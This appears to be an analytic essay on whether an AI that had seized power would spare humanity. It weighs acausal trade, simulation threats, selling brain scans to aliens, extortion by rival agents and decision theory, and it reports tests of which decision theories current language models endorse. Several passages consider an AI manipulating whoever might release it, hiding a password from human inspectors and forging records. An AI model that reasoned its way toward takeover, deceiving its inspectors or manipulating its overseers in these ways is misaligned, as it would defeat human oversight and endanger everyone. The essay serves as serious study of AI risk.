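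Matolcsi thinks the adult might well keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million on action figures. Wei Dai answered that keeping such a promise is easy for us because we soon run out of good uses for money, whereas future utilitarians could turn every extra planet into something they value. Matolcsi eventually made a weaker promise that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the present was and support the scheme with a significant part of his own resources, unless a serious new objection has come up.

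If the AI thinks there is only a one-in-a-hundred chance that survivors will pay, the survivors have to offer 100 times as much. Covering a month's delay would then take one part in 67 million of their wealth if *p* is 10%, which a small group could still afford, but one part in 600 if *p* is one in a million, which would need much wider support.

### Rival bids and extortion

Other agents can also make offers to the AI. Soares imagines a second AI, in another world that humans have lost, that will turn its last two planets into paperclips if the first AI turns its last planet into staples. People would have to outbid it. Matolcsi thinks they usually could, because people care about Earth in particular. A rival that was also attached to Earth in particular could force people to offer more, though he expects such rivals to be rare.

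Shlegeris worried mainly that strong commitments to acausal trade could be dangerous. For example, if survivors were known to give ten planets for every human population that an AI spared, an AI with no humans could create some, threaten them and collect the reward. Survivors would have to refuse to reward an AI for sparing humans who were in danger only because of the offer. To do that, they would have to predict what each AI would have done without it. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should make an unconditional promise until people understand how to deal with this kind of blackmail.

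### Selling copies of human minds

Soares thinks people who hope for rescue from outside should consider a simpler possibility, that an AI could scan human brains before destroying them and sell the scans if it later met aliens who wanted them. The aliens could pay in materials for paperclips, and neither side would have to predict someone it could never meet.

He arrived at this partly by simplifying one of Matolcsi's ideas. Successful humans could hide near a planet where aliens were about to build a dangerous AI, watch how it treated the aliens, and reward it with a star if it let them live. Soares pointed out that the humans could instead approach the AI openly and offer it a star for a copy of its makers. AIs that expected such offers would have a reason to keep copies of their makers.

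The aliens would be making this bargain, not humanity. They would spend their own wealth for their own reasons, and they might do so whatever people here had promised. Matolcsi thinks people deserve part of the credit, because their willingness to rescue others is evidence that others are willing to rescue them. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would have done the same. Soares later accepted that a fair number of aliens might act out of an obligation of this kind.

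Buyers might also want the copies for purposes people would hate, so Soares expects the outcome to be strange rather than pleasant. And an AI that plans to sell copies has no reason to leave anyone alive on Earth unless the aliens offer more for living people than for copies.

### Who has to predict whom?

A bargain with distant worlds might protect people alive today even if they can't predict what the AI will do. The distant party must predict it instead, without ever seeing Earth, and accurately enough that what it gives in return depends on whether the AI spares people. A civilization with its own superintelligence might manage this by studying the kinds of AI that societies like ours tend to build.

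The AI must also predict the distant party, and Greenblatt warns that it may have to do so too early. Sparing people would lose the AI the most during its takeover and just afterwards, when it isn't yet very good at predicting distant civilizations. Those civilizations would know this, and that their offer could hardly have influenced what the AI did then. One reader suggested that the AI could keep people alive until it was wise enough to evaluate the bargain, and kill them if the bargain turned out to be bad. Greenblatt replied that by then the AI would already have suffered most of the loss from sparing them.

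## Do the pessimistic replies rest on hidden predictions of their own?

Optimists have to predict that a superintelligence would find a reason to spare people, but their critics also make predictions about it. Soares and Yudkowsky assume at various points that it would always want more resources, that it could manipulate anyone, that it could become almost certain its inspectors had misunderstood it, that it would follow logical decision theory, and that it would refuse to give in to threats. They argue for some of these assumptions better than others.

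### An AI that never has enough

Yudkowsky does argue for the first assumption. He expects companies to keep building more ambitious AIs, and thinks one open-ended goal among a hundred would be enough to make an AI want the whole Sun. But an AI can always want more and still value its last galaxy much less than its first.

Suppose an AI values every doubling of its resources equally, starting from one galaxy. It needs about 34 doublings to reach 20 billion galaxies, so losing half its galaxies would remove only one thirty-fourth of the value, or about 3%. It would give up half its galaxies to avoid a 3% chance of being left with only one. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would do that only if the chance was at least about 50%.

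Matolcsi points out in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that people could also bargain harder with an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some huge but limited task. Without the first assumption, the critics can't rule out large concessions. They can still say that an indifferent AI needs some reason to make them, and an AI with modest wants might kill people simply because it considered them dangerous.

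### Manipulation and near-certainty

Soares treats it as almost obvious that a superintelligence could manipulate whoever was deciding whether to release it. He may be right, but he doesn't try to show this, and nobody knows how far persuasion can go. He doesn't need the assumption to argue against releasing the AI, because the owner of the box still couldn't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one. The assumption also doesn't apply to aliens or simulators, who decide for themselves.

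The idea that an AI could talk anyone into anything fits awkwardly with Soares's argument that an AI might kill people because they could build a second superintelligence. Such an AI could talk them out of building one. Soares could answer that killing them would be simpler, but then the AI's motive would be to save a little effort rather than to avoid a serious danger, and even a small reason to spare them might outweigh it.

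The near-certainty assumption matters only when people ask for very little, such as a single star system, or about one part in 10²⁴ of the AI's resources. Soares defends the assumption by arguing that inspectors who looked in the wrong place leave plenty of evidence that they did.

However, his comparison with 75 coin tosses requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. If the AI learns about the inspection from one archive, forging that archive would make all the evidence unreliable. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that someone forged the records to hide a successful inspection. Studying the records for longer can't bring its estimate far below that. Under the release condition, it might then have a reason to hand over as much as a trillionth of its resources, which is a trillion times what Soares was refusing. It would also have to consider equally far-fetched reasons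 for keeping them. So without near-certainty, Soares can't say that the AI has no reason to hand over anything, though optimists would still have to show that the reasons for handing resources over outweigh the reasons for keeping them.

### How the answer changes with the decision theory

The main argument for logical decision theory is that its followers do better. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* mocks causal decision theorists for ending up poorer than others in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and defying a blackmailer because it judges a pattern of behavior by how well it serves the agent. But *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld 2019) separates the question of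 which theory is right from the question of how to build an AI that follows it. A superintelligence might follow the wrong theory because of how people trained it.

Suppose, for example, an AI that has just seized power values controlling everything at 1, controlling everything except Earth at 0.99, and being switched off or locked up at 0.

In the first case, people could read its mind perfectly and released it only because they saw that it would spare them. An AI following causal decision theory takes its release as given, compares 1 with 0.99, and kills them. An AI following logical decision theory compares 0.99 with the 0 it would have got if it had been going to kill them, and spares them. (People who could read minds this well would never release the causal AI as it stood. If it expected the inspection, it would have a reason to alter itself beforehand so that it would keep its word.)

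In the second case nobody inspected the AI, but it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers will switch it off if it kills people. The causal AI expects 0.99 from sparing people and 0.5 from killing them, so it spares them. The logical AI considers whether anyone would have built the simulation if AIs like it ignored such threats. If nobody would have, it does best by ignoring the threats.

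| What the AI believes | Causal decision theory | Logical decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| People released it only because they foresaw that it would spare them | Kills them | Spares them |
| Simulators threaten it, and do so only because threats work | Spares them | Kills them |
| Simulators offer it a large enough reward | Spares them | Spares them |

Soares can dismiss threats from simulators only if the AI follows logical decision theory, but that theory also gives it a reason to keep some bargains. If the AI follows causal decision theory, his doubts about bargains become stronger, but his answer to the threats fails. A critic must therefore assume the same decision theory for both when discussing the same AI. Matolcsi's scheme depends less on this choice because it mainly offers rewards.

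### What current models say

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent does. They found that language models with a better understanding of decision theory also tended to prefer evidential to causal decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces this result with newer models and reports that both understanding and agreement with evidential theory rise when a model uses more computation to answer.

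DTBench, the current version of the questions, has 407 that test understanding and 130 that ask what the model itself would do. Epoch AI notes that random guessing would score 40% on the first group and that the second has no objectively correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 got 98% of the first group right.

Evidential and functional decision theory agree on most of these questions, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the two theories agreed, and it always gave the answer they recommended. In the other 12, it thought they disagreed, and it gave the answer functional decision theory recommended ten times.

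One of those ten was a blackmail problem. A perfect predictor sends a company a letter demanding $100 million in only two cases, either when there is no scandal and the company would pay, or when there is a scandal, which will cost $150 million, and the company would refuse. Evidential theory recommends paying once the letter has arrived, because paying is then evidence that there is no scandal. But if the chance of a scandal is 1%, a company that always pays loses $100.5 million on average, since it gets a letter whenever there is no scandal, while one that always refuses loses $1.5 million. Mythos 5 refused, as Soares expects a superintelligence would. It also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer they considered correct, so it may only have been repeating the paper.

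Simpler tests gave similar results. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct 100 times out of 100. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, seven leading models all took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers lean toward taking both boxes. The same essay cites a 2020 survey in which about 39% of them chose that answer, more than chose any other. A reader of *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a similar test from 2025, suspected that the models had picked up their view from LessWrong, because some of the models used that forum's vocabulary. Many supporters of logical decision theory write there.

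The 2026 test also included a version in which the closed box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. Two of the models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010. Evidential and logical decision theory both recommend switching unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate, so the switch is consistent with reasoning from principle, though the essay takes it as a sign that the two models weren't. Grok did the same calculation and still took one box, which looks more like sticking to a famous answer than applying the theory.

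### What they do, and what training does to them

Models don't always act on the theory they endorse. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine switched to full cooperation once the stated similarity reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a player described as 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher similarities.

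The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good. This suggests that an AI could cooperate readily with its copies and still see no reason to cooperate with people, whose reasoning is less like its own. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that the researchers had based on random noise.

Training can also change a model's theory. In the Kimi experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 1 point and mutual betrayal 0, while a lone betrayer earned 2 and its victim lost 1. The researchers played 16 attempts against one another at a time and reinforced those that scored above average. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator averages about 0.5 points and each betrayer 1.6, so the training reinforces betrayal, even though the copies all score 0 once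 they all betray.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct in an abstract discussion. On the DTBench questions about its own choices, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But Mallen also argues that reward-seekers will follow causal decision theory. Today's leading models give the logical assumption some support, but their makers could undermine it without meaning to.

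### Can we foresee the end without the path?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them isn't. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. An amateur playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves.

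This is a good reply to anyone who demands a detailed story of the takeover, but it does less to settle how a victorious AI would treat people. We can predict the result of the chess game because we know the program's goal. Whether the AI would kill people depends on what it wants and on what it thinks would happen to it if it did.

The critics have a similar answer about goals. They say most of the goals an AI could have leave no room for human welfare, so we can expect it not to care about people without knowing its exact goal, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket can expect to lose without knowing the winning numbers. Even if they are right, this shows only that an AI probably wouldn't care about people. It could still have a strategic reason to treat them well, and that reason wouldn't depend on it having one particular goal. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants gold obelisks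 would both be worse off if aliens attacked them. To rule out such reasons, the critics need to know something about the aliens, the simulators or the AI's other prospects, which are hard to predict.

Matolcsi therefore objects to saying that AI will kill literally everyone with a probability above 80%. He considers his simulation argument strong evidence against such confidence, and asks people either to stop making the claim or to explain where his argument goes wrong. The request is fair, because anyone that confident must give every optimistic argument a low chance of success. Suppose there are four such arguments, all equally likely to succeed and independent of each other, and any one of them would save some people. To be 80% sure that all four fail, a critic can give each at most a 5.4% chance of success. If they all succeed or fail together, each can have a 20% chance. The critic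 therefore needs either a strong objection to every argument or one objection that defeats them all. For example, several would fail at once if the AI ignored all speculative risks.

Optimists have the same problem within each argument. If an argument has four independent steps and each is 70% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 24% chance of being right.

How much evidence someone needs also depends on what they claim. An engineer who certifies a bridge has to show that it will hold under every load it is likely to carry. A colleague who wants to keep it closed only has to show a serious chance of collapse, though she needs much better evidence to say it will certainly collapse. Likewise, the critics don't need near-certainty to argue against building a superintelligence. Matolcsi rejects their confidence and thinks people should probably build one eventually, but he still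 opposes rushing towards it.

### Who is reasoning wishfully?

Soares says that people imagine kind simulators because they want things to be all right. Psychologists have found that wishes affect reasoning. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing and saw more faults in the other. Ziva Kunda concluded in a 1990 review that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them.

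Disliking a conclusion can also improve reasoning. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 2002 that people did better on a logic puzzle about testing a rule when the rule, if true, meant they would probably die early. These participants looked for evidence that could disprove the rule, which people usually neglect to do on this puzzle. Optimists are therefore likely to be better at finding mistakes in the case for doom than in their own arguments.

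Critics of optimism also have motives, since someone who has warned of disaster for years may not welcome an argument that it is less likely. Matolcsi complains that Soares's essay refuted weak versions of the simulation argument and left a stronger one, which Soares partly accepted, to the comments. He also finds it strange to warn parents that AI will kill their children and then object that a successful civilization might prefer to spend a billionth of its resources on something more fun than saving those children. Both complaints may be fair, but neither is evidence about whether a surviving civilization would spend the resources.

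Soares usefully suggests asking how the AI could get the most paperclips, instead of picturing people and a paperclip maximizer living side by side and then looking for a way to justify the picture. Asking this led him to the idea of hiding a password from human inspectors. The same question can have an optimistic answer. If killing everyone would save an AI a month but sparing them would protect it from a larger expected loss, it gets more paperclips by sparing them. Whether there is such a loss depends on who else exists and what they would do, and neither side's motives in this debate are evidence about that.
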